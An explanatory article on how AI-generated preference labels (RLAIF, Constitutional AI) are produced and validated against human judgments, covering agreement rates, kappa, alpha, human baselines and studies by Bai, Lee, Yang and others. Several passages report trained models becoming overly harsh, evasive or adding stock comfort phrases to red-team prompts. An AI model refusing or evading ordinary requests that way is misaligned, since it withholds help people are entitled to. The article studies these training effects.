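# Validating AI-generated preference labels against human judgments

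## How AI preference labels are made

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Language model developers collect thousands of these labels to train chatbots to be more useful and less harmful. At first people supplied the labels, but since the end of 2022 developers have increasingly used language models instead, often giving them written principles to apply. Validating these AI-generated labels means comparing them with human judgments to find out whether and where the model's choices differ from those people would make.

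### Labels, preference models and policies

Developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People and models also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, as Lambert notes in the textbook chapter *Preference Data*. However, the label is only relative, so when both responses in a pair are wrong, the "chosen" one is only less wrong than the other.

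The standard way to train on such labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an early version at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. Those working on helpfulness picked the more helpful and honest response. Those working on harmlessness tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the researchers treated the other response as the better one. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as either-or choices of equal weight.

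Researchers then use the labels to train a preference model, also called a reward model. This second language model gives any response a score. If one response scores Δ higher than another, the model predicts that a person would pick it with probability 1/(1 + e^−Δ), which is 50 percent when Δ is 0, about 73 percent when it is 1 and about 88 percent when it is 2. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

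The last step trains the policy, the model that users will eventually talk to. The policy writes responses, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Nobody grades the responses during this step, because the preference model stands in for the people who made the labels. A systematic error in the labels therefore carries over into the scores, and training makes the responses that benefit from it more likely.

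Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) differs from RLHF in the labelling step, where a language model compares the two responses instead of a human. Everything after that can stay the same. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as replacing P_human(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), the probability that a human rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ on prompt x, with P_AI(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x). In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested this change by training preference models from the same kind of starting model on the same datasets, once with the original human labels and once with AI labels.

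AI labels are appealing in large part because they cost less. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, another chapter of the textbook, Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, and an AI label less than a cent.

### The labelling stage of Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) introduced the method that gave RLAIF its name. The researchers set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They instead wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution. They argued that anyone can read a page of principles, unlike tens of thousands of human labels, which nobody can take in as a whole. Changing the goal of training would also require only rewriting a sentence, without collecting new data.

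Before the labelling stage, the researchers took a model trained only on human helpfulness labels and gave it red-team prompts, which are meant to provoke harmful responses. They had the model criticise and rewrite its own responses, then trained a fresh model on the rewritten versions. The fresh model became the starting policy and also wrote the responses used in the labelling stage.

This model wrote two responses to each red-team prompt, and a separate AI labeller, which the paper calls the feedback model, compared them. For each pair, the researchers drew one principle at random from a set of 16. One of the shortest is "Please choose the response that is the most helpful, honest, and harmless." Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in an ad hoc way, and the principles vary. Several name particular harms, such as racism or encouragement of crime. Under another, the labeller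 picks the response that sounds more like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. Three include wording against preachy, accusatory or condescending responses, which the researchers found helpful when their models became too harsh. A few don't mention harm and call only for the friendlier or more respectful answer, so some of the harmlessness labels in the data were closer to judgments of manners.

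The AI labeled each pair of responses once, using one principle drawn from 16, so each label could reflect the quirks of its principle. Training the preference model on pairs judged under all 16 principles averaged out these quirks. Bai and colleagues report that this made the model notably more robust than using one principle throughout, though they describe the comparison as qualitative.

The labeller received the conversation, the principle and the two responses as a multiple-choice question. The responses were marked (A) and (B), and the text ended with "The answer is:". In the basic version, the labeller was a pretrained language model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers therefore put several solved examples of the task before the question, a technique called few-shot prompting. After a few questions that end in a letter,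 such a model will very probably continue the last one with a letter too. Each example had its own randomly drawn principle.

The researchers did not simply take the letter. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, usually stored as a logarithm, and they read off the log-probabilities of (A) and (B). They then rescaled the two so that they sum to one:

P(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are the log-probabilities of (A) and (B).

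In a hypothetical example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked shed to take back a ladder. Response A explains how to unscrew the hinges. Response B advises the user to knock or leave a note, and mentions that going in without permission may be trespass. The drawn principle is to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The labeller assigns log-probabilities of −2.12 to (A) and −0.73 to (B), which correspond to probabilities of 0.12 and 0.48. The researchers ignore the remaining 0.40, which is the probability of continuations other than these two letters. Rescaling gives 0.12/0.60 = 0.20 for A and 0.48/0.60 = 0.80 for B. The prompt, the two responses and the pair of numbers (0.20, 0.80) then enter the training data. Under a different principle, such as choosing the most cordial answer, a warmly worded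 A might have scored much closer to B.

### Soft, hard and clamped labels

A label such as (0.20, 0.80) is a soft label. The hard version is (0, 1), which keeps the choice but drops the degree of confidence. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. They suspect this is because the labeller's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that when it put 80 percent on one response, that response was better about 80 percent of the time.

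They also tried to improve the labeller's judgments by having it reason before it answered. They used the model trained on human helpfulness labels, because it wrote better explanations than a pretrained model, and instructed it to think step by step. The labeller then wrote a short argument, called a "chain of thought", and chose a letter at the end.

When the labeller wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities no longer measured doubt about the comparison. The reasoning usually ends by naming the better option, and once the text contains "so option (B) is better", the labeller puts nearly all its probability on (B), whether the case was clear or close. The researchers could have sampled several arguments for each pair and averaged the results, using several times as much computation. Instead, they clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a fixed range to the nearest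 end of it. A range of 20 to 80 percent improved results slightly. A range of 40 to 60 percent improved them further, and they used it for their main results. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

The loss function suggests why. Preference models learn from soft labels by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty for the distance between the predicted probability and the label. If the label puts probability q on response B, the penalty for that pair is smallest when B outscores A by ln(q/(1 − q)). For the ladder example this gives:

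| Label for the pair | Probability on B | Score gap with the smallest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, without reasoning | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Hard | 1.00 | no limit |
| With reasoning, unclamped | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| With reasoning, clamped to 20–80 percent | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| With reasoning, clamped to 40–60 percent | 0.60 | 0.41 |

A real preference model fits many thousands of pairs at once and will not match each of these gaps exactly. But the gap is the extra reward the policy gets for writing like B, and the unclamped label makes the target gap about eleven times as large as the label clamped at 60 percent does. Such a large reward for sounding slightly more harmless encourages the policy to overdo it. Bai and colleagues saw this in models they had trained for too long, which sometimes responded too harshly and sometimes added stock phrases of comfort to nearly every answer to a red-team prompt.

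When almost every raw probability lies near 0 or 1, clamping turns almost every label into (0.40, 0.60) or (0.60, 0.40), so the labels no longer distinguish obvious cases from toss-ups. The 60 percent is a setting that worked, not an estimate of how often the labeller is right. Clamping also weakens a wrong label but doesn't reverse it, so if the labeller errs in the same direction on many similar pairs, the preference model still learns the error.

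Later work follows the same outline but changes the details. Lee and colleagues found that the order of the two responses could sway the labeller, especially if it was a small model, so they asked each question twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. They also tried a variant without preference labels, in which a language model rates each of the policy's responses from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning and the rating serves as the reward. This variant leaves no stored comparisons to check afterwards. Having the labeller reason before it chooses was an experiment in 2022 and has since become the more common practice, according to Lambert.

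Lambert now calls RLAIF a default method for training language models, although leading laboratories still value human preference data highly. According to the textbook's chapter on human preference data, the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Anthropic's current constitution for its model Claude is a long explanatory document that replaced the old list. The company wrote in January 2026 that Claude uses this constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses.

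### What the AI labels replaced

The original method relied on human labels more than its name suggests. Bai and colleagues trained their preference model on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, one for each red-team prompt. AI labels therefore made up about 57 percent of the total. People also wrote the principles and the solved examples. The researchers could have mixed human and AI labels for both qualities, but they kept them separate to show what the technique could do alone.

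Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the red-team prompts in the harmlessness data, and a language model generated the other 140,335. For roughly three-quarters of that data, no person wrote the prompt, either response, or the label.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. This is a practitioner's generalisation, not a measurement, and crowdworkers have shared habits too. Still, twenty tired or careless workers will make many different mistakes, which partly cancel out over a large dataset. An AI labeller that misreads a certain kind of request may misread it the same way every time, and a preference model trained on its labels has nothing in its harmlessness data to correct the error. Bai and colleagues tested AI labelling on 438 separate comparisons with known answers, but no human had labelled the 182,831 pairs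 used for training, so there were no human judgments to check those labels against.

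## How agreement between AI and human labels is measured

The simplest way to check an AI labeller is to give it pairs that people have already judged and count how often it picks the same response. The result is the agreement rate, which Lee and colleagues call "AI labeler alignment" and compute as

z = (1/D) · Σᵢ 1[argmaxⱼ Pᵢⱼ = hᵢ]

D is the number of pairs, Pᵢⱼ is the probability the labeller gives to response j in pair i, and hᵢ is the response the human rater chose. The argmax is the response with the higher probability, and the bracket equals 1 if the human also chose that response and 0 otherwise. A soft label of (0.6, 0.4) becomes (1, 0), and the pair scores 1 if the human preferred the first response. With its best prompt, Lee and colleagues' largest labeller matched the human choice on 78 percent of pairs of summaries of Reddit posts.

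Rounding discards the labeller's confidence. Labels of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01) count the same, although Lee and colleagues train their preference models on the unrounded numbers. Two labellers can therefore have the same agreement rate but produce very different training data. Suppose each matches the human on 78 pairs out of 100. One always puts 95 percent on its choice. The other puts 90 percent on its choice when it matches the human and 55 percent when it doesn't. The average cross-entropy against the human choices, where lower is better, is 0.70 for the overconfident labeller and 0.26 for the cautious one. A labeller that answered 50–50 on every pair would get 0.69, slightly better than the overconfident labeller.

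Clamping doesn't change which response the label favors, so the clamped and unclamped labels in Constitutional AI would also have had identical agreement rates, even though they produced different results in training.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared ways of extracting a verdict from a language model and found that taking the mean of its probability distribution consistently beat taking the single most likely answer. With only two options and one question, both methods pick the same winner. They can differ on finer scales, or when researchers combine several answers. If a labeller gives response A a 90 percent probability of being better when the responses are shown in one order and 40 percent in the other, the average is 65 percent and A wins. Rounding each answer first would give each response one vote.

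### Correcting for chance

A labeller that flips a coin will match the human on half of the pairs, so 78 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate, and pₑ is the rate expected if the two labellers picked each option as often as they actually do, but without looking at the items. If the AI picks the first response in a fraction a of the pairs and the human in a fraction h, then pₑ = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h).

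When researchers put the two responses in random order, the human's choice comes first about half the time. With h = 0.5, pₑ is 0.5 no matter how often the AI picks the first response, and the formula simplifies to κ = 2pₒ − 1. Kappa is then the agreement rate on a different scale, so 78 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.56 and 75 percent gives 0.50.

The shuffling does affect kappa, though. Suppose a dataset always lists the human's preferred response first and nobody shuffles the order. Then h is 1, and the AI agrees with the human exactly when it picks the first response, so a and pₒ are both 0.78. That makes pₑ 0.78 as well, and kappa drops from 0.56 to 0 even though no label has changed.

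Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between labels on the same item and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to items at random. Alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with scales on which 3 is closer to 4 than to 9. It estimates chance agreement from all raters' labels pooled together, while Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own label frequencies. In practice the choice of coefficient often makes little difference. In *PerSo* (2026), a study of how well language models understand people in persuasion scenarios, three annotators labelled beliefs, emotions and intentions, with alphas of 0.911, 0.625 and 0.711. Fleiss' kappa, a measure related to Cohen's for more than two raters, was 0.911, 0.622 and 0.708. On a large set of pairs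 with the two responses in random order, alpha is about 2p − 1, where p is the agreement rate.

Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8 and discard data below 0.667. On shuffled pairs, those limits correspond to agreement rates of 90 and 83 percent. Human raters who agree on 75 percent of pairs reach an alpha of only 0.5, so researchers following this convention would have to discard a lot of human preference data. But the convention comes from work where trained coders apply a shared codebook, whereas crowdworkers mostly go by their own idea of "helpful".

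Correcting for chance is essential when labellers judge responses one at a time, as harmless or harmful. If human labellers mark 90 percent of the responses in a test set as harmless, a program that labels every response harmless agrees with them 90 percent of the time. The agreement expected by chance is also 90 percent (1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1), so the program's kappa is 0.

An AI judge that misses most errors can still have a high agreement rate if the test set contains few errors. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 language models judge feedback that the same 14 models had written on 366 buggy high-school Python programs. The models recognised more than 96 percent of the correct feedback but less than 25 percent of the incorrect feedback. If 90 percent of the feedback in a test set were correct, a model with rates of exactly 96 and 25 percent would agree with the reference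 labels 89 percent of the time, with a kappa of about 0.25. If only half of the feedback were correct, its agreement rate would fall to about 60 percent.

Kappa has its own weakness on lopsided data, because it falls as one label becomes rarer even if the labeller's error rates don't change. A labeller that gets 95 percent of harmless responses and 95 percent of harmful responses right has a kappa of 0.90 when half the responses are harmful, 0.76 when one in ten is, and 0.26 when one in a hundred is. Kappas from datasets with different shares of harmful responses are therefore not comparable. Reporting the error rates on harmless and harmful responses separately avoids this problem. *PerSo* had a similar problem with annotators' ratings of answer quality, and reported no agreement coefficient for them because most were near the top of the scale.

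### The human baseline

People disagree about preferences, so researchers usually compare the AI's agreement rate with a human baseline, the rate at which human raters agree with one another on the same task. Lee and colleagues compared their AI labeller's 78 percent agreement rate with an earlier estimate of 73 to 77 percent for human raters and concluded that the labeller "performs well in absolute terms".

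It is tempting to treat the baseline as a ceiling, so that an AI at 78 percent has no room left to improve. But two raters who disagree can't both be right, and each disagreement may be the fault of either one. Suppose every pair has a right answer, each rater finds it with probability r, and they err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

r² + (1 − r)² = 0.75

Solving for r gives about 0.85, so each rater is right about 85 percent of the time. A perfect labeller would match a single rater only when that rater was right, so the ceiling on agreement is also about 85 percent, ten points above the baseline.

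If an AI is right with probability q and a single rater with probability r, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is qr + (1 − q)(1 − r). If the rater is right about 85 percent of the time, an agreement rate of 78 percent, three points above the human baseline, would mean that the AI is right about 90 percent of the time.

All of this depends on independence, meaning that if one rater gets a pair wrong, the others are no more likely than usual to get it wrong too. Real raters share habits. They may all prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, for example. Suppose one pair in ten misleads every rater, and that they err independently on the rest. If they still agree 75 percent of the time overall, the other numbers change:

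| | Independent errors | One pair in ten misleads every rater |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 75% | 75% |
| Each rater is right | 85% | 75% |
| A perfect labeller matches one rater | 85% | 75% |
| An AI that matches one rater 78% of the time is right | 90% | 80%, if the same pairs mislead it |

In the right-hand column, a perfect labeller matches a rater only 75 percent of the time, because it disagrees with the raters on every misleading pair. A labeller that makes the raters' mistakes on those pairs but no others would match a rater 85 percent of the time. An AI at 78 percent must therefore share at least some of these mistakes. At that agreement rate, it is right on about 80 percent of the pairs if it shares all of the mistakes, but could be right on as many as 97 percent if it shares only three in ten.

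Pairs with no clearly better response also limit how often a labeller can agree with human raters. If raters always get half of the pairs right and choose at random on the other half, they again agree with each other 75 percent of the time. No labeller can predict the random choices, so on average none can match a rater more than 75 percent of the time.

The baseline also has to come from the same pairs as the AI's score, but in Lee and colleagues' comparison it didn't. They computed the 78 percent only on pairs where the human rater had expressed high confidence, while the 73 to 77 percent was an estimate for the whole dataset. Confident choices are probably easier to match, so the labeller's small lead might well disappear if both figures came from the same pairs.

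*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) shows how much the selection of items can matter. It reused human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, of how persuasive an image was for a given message. Alpha was 0.151 on the original scale. Converting each person's ratings into yes-or-no votes raised it to 0.292, and then keeping only the items on which at least 75 percent of the votes agreed raised it to 0.500, although the raters were no more reliable than before.

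### Majority votes and single raters

Many researchers collect several human labels per item and compare the AI with the majority. A majority vote is more reliable than its members, because scattered errors tend to get outvoted. Under the independence assumption, an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, measured against raters who are each right 85 percent of the time, would have these agreement rates:

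| Human reference | AI's agreement rate |
|---|---|
| One rater | 78% |
| Majority of three | 85% |
| Majority of five | 88% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 90% |

The AI is the same in every row. Comparing its agreement with the majority label to the agreement between two individuals therefore overstates how well the AI does relative to people, because a majority label is less noisy than one person's label.

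Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of number in *STATe-of-Thoughts*. They were building a system that writes persuasive arguments and wanted to know whether the judgments of GPT-5-mini, the model that evaluated the arguments, matched people's preferences. They drew up 50 pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics and analysed the choices of 288 online participants. Each participant picked the more persuasive argument in ten pairs, with no ties allowed. Each pair received about 58 votes.

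GPT-5-mini agreed with the human majority on 72 percent of the 50 pairs. Two people agreed with each other only 56 percent of the time, for an alpha of 0.118, very close to 2 × 0.56 − 1. The researchers describe the model's 72 percent as "substantially above the human pairwise baseline", but this compares agreement with the majority to agreement between individuals. Their results also include a fairer baseline, since a single participant agreed with the majority 65 percent of the time on average. Against that baseline, the model's lead falls from 16 points to 7, which is small because four pairs going the other way would erase it.

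The model's rate of agreement with one person can also be estimated from how often each picks the majority's choice, which is 72 percent of the time for the model and 65 percent for a person. If they match the majority independently of each other, they pick the same argument in 0.72 × 0.65 + 0.28 × 0.35 of cases, or about 57 percent. The model did somewhat better on pairs where people agreed more strongly, which raises the estimate to about 59 percent. Two people pick the same argument 56 percent of the time, so by this measure GPT-5-mini predicts one participant's choices about as well as another participant does, or slightly better. Bamberger and colleagues also ran a replacement test to check directly whether the model could stand in for one of the raters.

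A pair can have a majority choice even when people barely agree on it. On 17 of the pairs, two participants agreed only 51.5 percent of the time, barely more than chance. GPT-5-mini matched the majority on 12 of those 17 pairs, and these matches count as much towards the 72 percent as matches on pairs where people had clear preferences.

### Pairs with more than one defensible answer

The arithmetic so far assumes that every pair has a right answer, which raters sometimes miss. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this is often false. They use "rating indeterminacy" to mean that the criteria allow several valid readings, so a rater may consider more than one answer reasonable. For example, if one response is short and clear and the other is long and thorough, a careful rater could accept either as the more helpful.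 Most rating forms still require the rater to pick one, a format called forced choice.

A problem arises when people and models choose differently between two acceptable responses. Suppose a test has 100 pairs, 60 of which have a clear winner. On the other 40, people find both responses acceptable, but the form requires a choice and they usually pick the shorter one. Labeller X is accurate on the clear pairs but tends to pick the longer response on the rest. Labeller Y makes more mistakes on the clear pairs but tends to pick the shorter response on the rest, as people do.

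| | Labeller X | Labeller Y |
|---|---|---|
| Matches people on the 60 clear pairs | 57 | 48 |
| Matches people on the 40 open pairs | 10 | 36 |
| Agreement rate | 67% | 84% |
| Picks a response that people find acceptable | 97% | 88% |

Anyone choosing by agreement rate would take Y, which picks the worse response four times as often as X.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for a response set, meaning every answer they consider reasonable. If 70 percent of raters accept only response A, 10 percent accept only B, and 20 percent accept both, then 90 percent accept A and 30 percent accept B. The AI also gives response sets, over repeated runs, and the researchers calculate the mean squared difference between its acceptance rates and the human ones. They also consider a simpler measure, coverage, which is how often the AI's single choice is among the acceptable answers. An answer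 counts as acceptable if enough raters include it in their response sets.

Researchers can't recover this information from forced choices. If the undecided 20 percent split evenly, the form records 80 percent for A and 20 percent for B. It would record the same result if 80 percent of raters accepted only A and 20 percent accepted only B. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that even when raters make no errors, nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices unless the form has a separate option for each possible set. For preference labels, that would mean adding a third option such as "either is fine".

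In simulations for the same version, AI judges selected using one rating per item on a complete form did as well as judges selected using three ratings per item on an incomplete one. However, the simulated raters held every possible response set equally often on average, which deliberately built in a lot of ambiguity. The simulations show that forced choice can mislead badly, but not how often it does.

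The published version has more realistic evidence, from 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31 percent worse than judges selected using response sets, though the typical gap was smaller.

A case study in the earlier version suggests when the problem is serious. Guerdan and colleagues compared five models on a public dataset of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. One answer combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who gave it would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 20 percent or less, the model with the highest ordinary agreement was also the one whose decisions to keep or remove a comment most often matched the human raters'. When they assumed 40 percent, the same model had the highest ordinary agreement, but its decisions matched the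 raters' on only 42 percent of comments, while another model's matched on all of them.

Using response sets didn't guarantee a good choice of model either. Choosing by coverage gave the best model at the low settings and one within four points of it at 40 percent. But when the researchers assumed that nobody who gave the combined answer would have accepted "toxic", choosing by mean squared difference gave a model that matched the raters on 6 percent of comments, compared with 61 percent for the best model. So the best measure depends on how many raters are undecided, which forced-choice data don't record.

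Forced choices are likely to be a problem for harmlessness labels, because two polite refusals can be equally safe. When Lee and colleagues evaluated their finished policies, they found that many responses were equally safe and hard to rank, so they had people judge each response separately as harmless or harmful. They still scored the AI labeller on forced choices, because the dataset's labels were in that form.

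When only forced choices are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the AI's probabilities with the share of people who chose each answer, so that a 55–45 split among people isn't treated as a firm verdict. This requires several human votes per pair. Bamberger and colleagues had about 58 votes per pair and found a correlation of 0.49 between the model's choices and the share of participants who preferred each argument. The preference datasets that Lee and colleagues used record only one person's choice for each pair.

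## Agreement with stored human labels on harmlessness and helpfulness

Several tests of AI labellers reuse the human labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that crowdworkers made for its 2022 assistant. However, Anthropic's researchers justified AI harmlessness labels with a test whose answer key they had written themselves.

### The 438 comparison questions

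Bai and colleagues tested whether a language model could recognise the better of two responses before using a model's labels for training. They used 438 questions, each a conversation that ends in two possible responses. Anthropic researchers had written 221 of them for an earlier paper and had ranked the responses by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. By late 2022 models picked the researchers' preferred response on well over 90 percent of these, which made it hard to distinguish between good labellers. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote 217 harder questions, mostly about subtle harms. In some of them, the correct response is both harmless and helpful, and the other is evasive.

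They tested two kinds of model on these questions. Preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels scored both responses, and got a question right if the better response scored higher. Pretrained language models, and a model trained on human helpfulness labels, answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, as an AI labeller does. Larger AI labellers were more accurate. Reasoning step by step before answering improved the larger ones significantly, and averaging the probabilities from five separate chains of thought added a little more. The researchers expected from these trends that labellers larger than their own 52-billion-parameter ones would be competitive with the preference models.

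They also used these questions to check calibration. The 52-billion-parameter labeller's probabilities were reasonably close to how often it was right, which supports using soft labels on questions of this kind. But the researchers had written each question to have a better and a worse answer. In the training data, both responses came from the same model answering the same prompt, so many pairs probably differed much less, and the labeller could be overconfident on them even though it was well calibrated on the written questions.

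All of these scores measure agreement with Anthropic's own researchers. Bai and colleagues concluded that large models "may already be approaching the performance of crowdworkers" at assessing harmful behaviour, but they compared the labellers with preference models trained on crowdworkers' labels. When Anthropic collected those labels, it had simply asked workers about harm, and Bai and colleagues think this taught the preference models to reward evasive answers. Some of the new questions count the evasive answer as wrong, which puts the preference models at a disadvantage. A labeller could therefore catch up with them partly by marking down evasive answers, as the researchers now do, without being any better at recognising harm.

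A smaller test in the same paper did use crowdworkers' judgments. The labeller had to say whether the assistant had behaved harmfully or ethically in each of 254 red-team conversations. The researchers kept only conversations that both the crowdworker who held them and an independent reviewer had given the lowest or highest possible harmfulness score. Solved examples and step-by-step reasoning again improved accuracy significantly. But the selection removed every conversation that either person had found moderately harmful, and a labeller is most likely to misjudge those.

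### PaLM 2 and the crowdworkers' choices

Lee and colleagues tested AI labellers on the kind of data that developers actually train on. Their labellers came from PaLM 2, a family of Google language models released in 2023, and had learned to follow instructions but had not gone through reinforcement learning. The researchers drew between 3,000 and 4,000 stored pairs for each of three tasks. The helpfulness and harmlessness pairs came from HH-RLHF, and the third set contained the summaries of Reddit posts. They then varied the prompt, with these results for the largest labeller:

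| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short instruction, two solved examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | **72.1%** |
| Short instruction, reasoning first | 77.5% | **69.1%** | 70.6% |
| Detailed instruction | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed instruction, two solved examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed instruction, reasoning first | **78.0%** | 67.8% | 70.1% |

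The best prompts beat the short instruction by 1.9 points on summaries, 1.3 on helpfulness and 2.7 on harmlessness. (The paper's text gives the last gain as 1.7 points, but its table shows a rise from 69.4 to 72.1.) With 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, sampling error alone can move an agreement rate of 70 percent by about 1.5 points either way. Comparisons between prompts are more precise because the researchers tested every prompt on the same pairs. But they also used those pairs both to pick the best of about ten prompts and to report its score, which favours prompts that scored well partly by chance.

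The detailed instruction resembled the guidance that human raters usually get, so it is the closest thing in this experiment to a set of written principles. It raised agreement on summaries by 1.3 points but made almost no difference on helpfulness and harmlessness. Lee and colleagues suggest that summarising is more complex, while helpfulness and harmlessness are easier to grasp without instructions. Another possible reason is that the HH-RLHF crowdworkers had mostly followed their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful", so spelling out criteria would not necessarily bring a labeller closer to their choices. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) found a gap between the human choices in HH-RLHF and those that a list of principles would favour.

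Solved examples raised agreement only on harmlessness. The gain appeared with both the short and the detailed instruction, so it is probably real. On the other tasks, examples tended to lower agreement, and using eight cut agreement on summaries to 69.8 percent. To rule out a badly chosen example, the researchers repeated the one-example test on summaries ten times with a different example each time. The best run only equalled the score without examples. Perhaps the harmlessness examples showed the labeller what the crowdworkers had counted as harm, which it could not infer from the instruction.

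Averaging several chains of thought always lowered agreement with the stored labels, although Bai and colleagues had found a small benefit on their own questions. Prompting advice from one test set may therefore not carry over to another.

The size of the labeller mattered more than the wording of the prompt. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of size only on summaries, where the largest model agreed with the human labels 78.0 percent of the time, the middle one 73.8 percent and the smallest 62.7 percent. Part of the drop may come from the smaller models' stronger tendency to favour a response because of its position.

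The summary scores cover only pairs with a confident human label (1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale). The researchers applied no such filter to the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, which therefore include close calls. The filter could account for some or all of the six-to-nine-point gap between the tasks, so these figures don't establish that AI labellers judge summaries better than they judge harm.

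Lee and colleagues report a human baseline for summaries, though not from the same filtered pairs. They report none for helpfulness or harmlessness, which makes an agreement rate such as 72.1 percent hard to interpret. Suppose crowdworkers would agree with one another on 65 percent of the harmlessness pairs. If everyone errs independently, the formulas from the previous section imply that the labeller is right about 90 percent of the time. If crowdworkers would instead agree on 80 percent of the pairs, the same 72.1 percent implies that the labeller is right only about 79 percent of the time, compared with about 89 percent for a single crowdworker.

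### Agreement below chance

Yang, Klein and colleagues (*RLCD*, 2023) got much worse results when they rebuilt the labelling stage of Constitutional AI with open models, as a baseline for their own method. RLCD replaces the labeller with two prompts, one asking a model for a good response and one for a bad response, and records the first response as preferred.

Two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, wrote pairs of responses to HH-RLHF prompts and labelled them. To label harmlessness, the models applied the 16 principles from Constitutional AI, but not its solved examples. The researchers trained preference models on these labels and tested them on 2,000 pairs with stored human labels. They later repeated the harmlessness part with the solved examples Anthropic had published.

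| How the training labels were made | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| AI labeller, 7 billion parameters | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| AI labeller, 30 billion parameters | 45.7% | 66.2% |
| AI labeller, 7 billion, with solved examples | 40.6% | – |
| AI labeller, 30 billion, with solved examples | 57.0% | – |
| RLCD, 7 billion parameters | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| RLCD, 30 billion parameters | 55.9% | 66.7% |

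The preference model trained on the smallest AI labeller's labels agreed with human harmlessness judgments only 35.6 percent of the time, while a model that had learned nothing about harm would agree half the time. The labels therefore did contain information about harm, but in the wrong direction. Reversing all of the model's preferences would have given 64.4 percent agreement, higher than any harmlessness score in the table. Because the error was systematic, more labels of the same kind would not have helped.

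On average, this preference model gave the response that people preferred a probability of 0.492, so when it was wrong, the margin was usually small. The labels were also often close to an even split. In one example, a user wants to make an insulting claim about someone, and both responses help. The 7-billion-parameter labeller gave the two responses probabilities of 0.42 and 0.58, and about 60 percent of its labels were closer to even than that.

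Yang and colleagues suggest several explanations. Some of the 16 principles also call for a helpful answer, and the most helpful answer to a harmful request is often the most harmful one. This fits the table, where the same labellers did reasonably well on helpfulness. Small pretrained models may also react to single words. When asked which response is "less harmful", such a model may pick the more harmful one because the word "harmful" is in the question. Yang and colleagues also note that in Bai and colleagues' test on red-team conversations, models seemed to need both solved examples and well over 10 billion parameters to beat chance. Finally, they point out that the human labels may contain errors or biases.

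A further experiment suggests that the mention of helpfulness was not the only problem. In four new principles, Yang and colleagues asked only for the less harmful, less toxic, more ethical or less offensive response. The policy trained on the 7-billion-parameter labeller's choices still did poorly when GPT-4 compared its answers with those of other policies. This result doesn't count against the explanation about single words, because three of the four principles contain the word for the bad quality.

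Errors in the human labels probably don't explain much of the shortfall, because PaLM 2 matched about 70 percent of the harmlessness labels in the same dataset. The follow-up with solved examples fits the explanation about scale and prompting better, because the examples raised both labellers' scores but only the larger labeller scored above chance.

These figures measure the accuracy of preference models trained on the labels, not the accuracy of the labels themselves. The models were trained on LLaMA's responses but tested on responses from Anthropic's models, which may have lowered their accuracy. However, preference models trained on the helpfulness labels were tested the same way and scored 60 to 66 percent.

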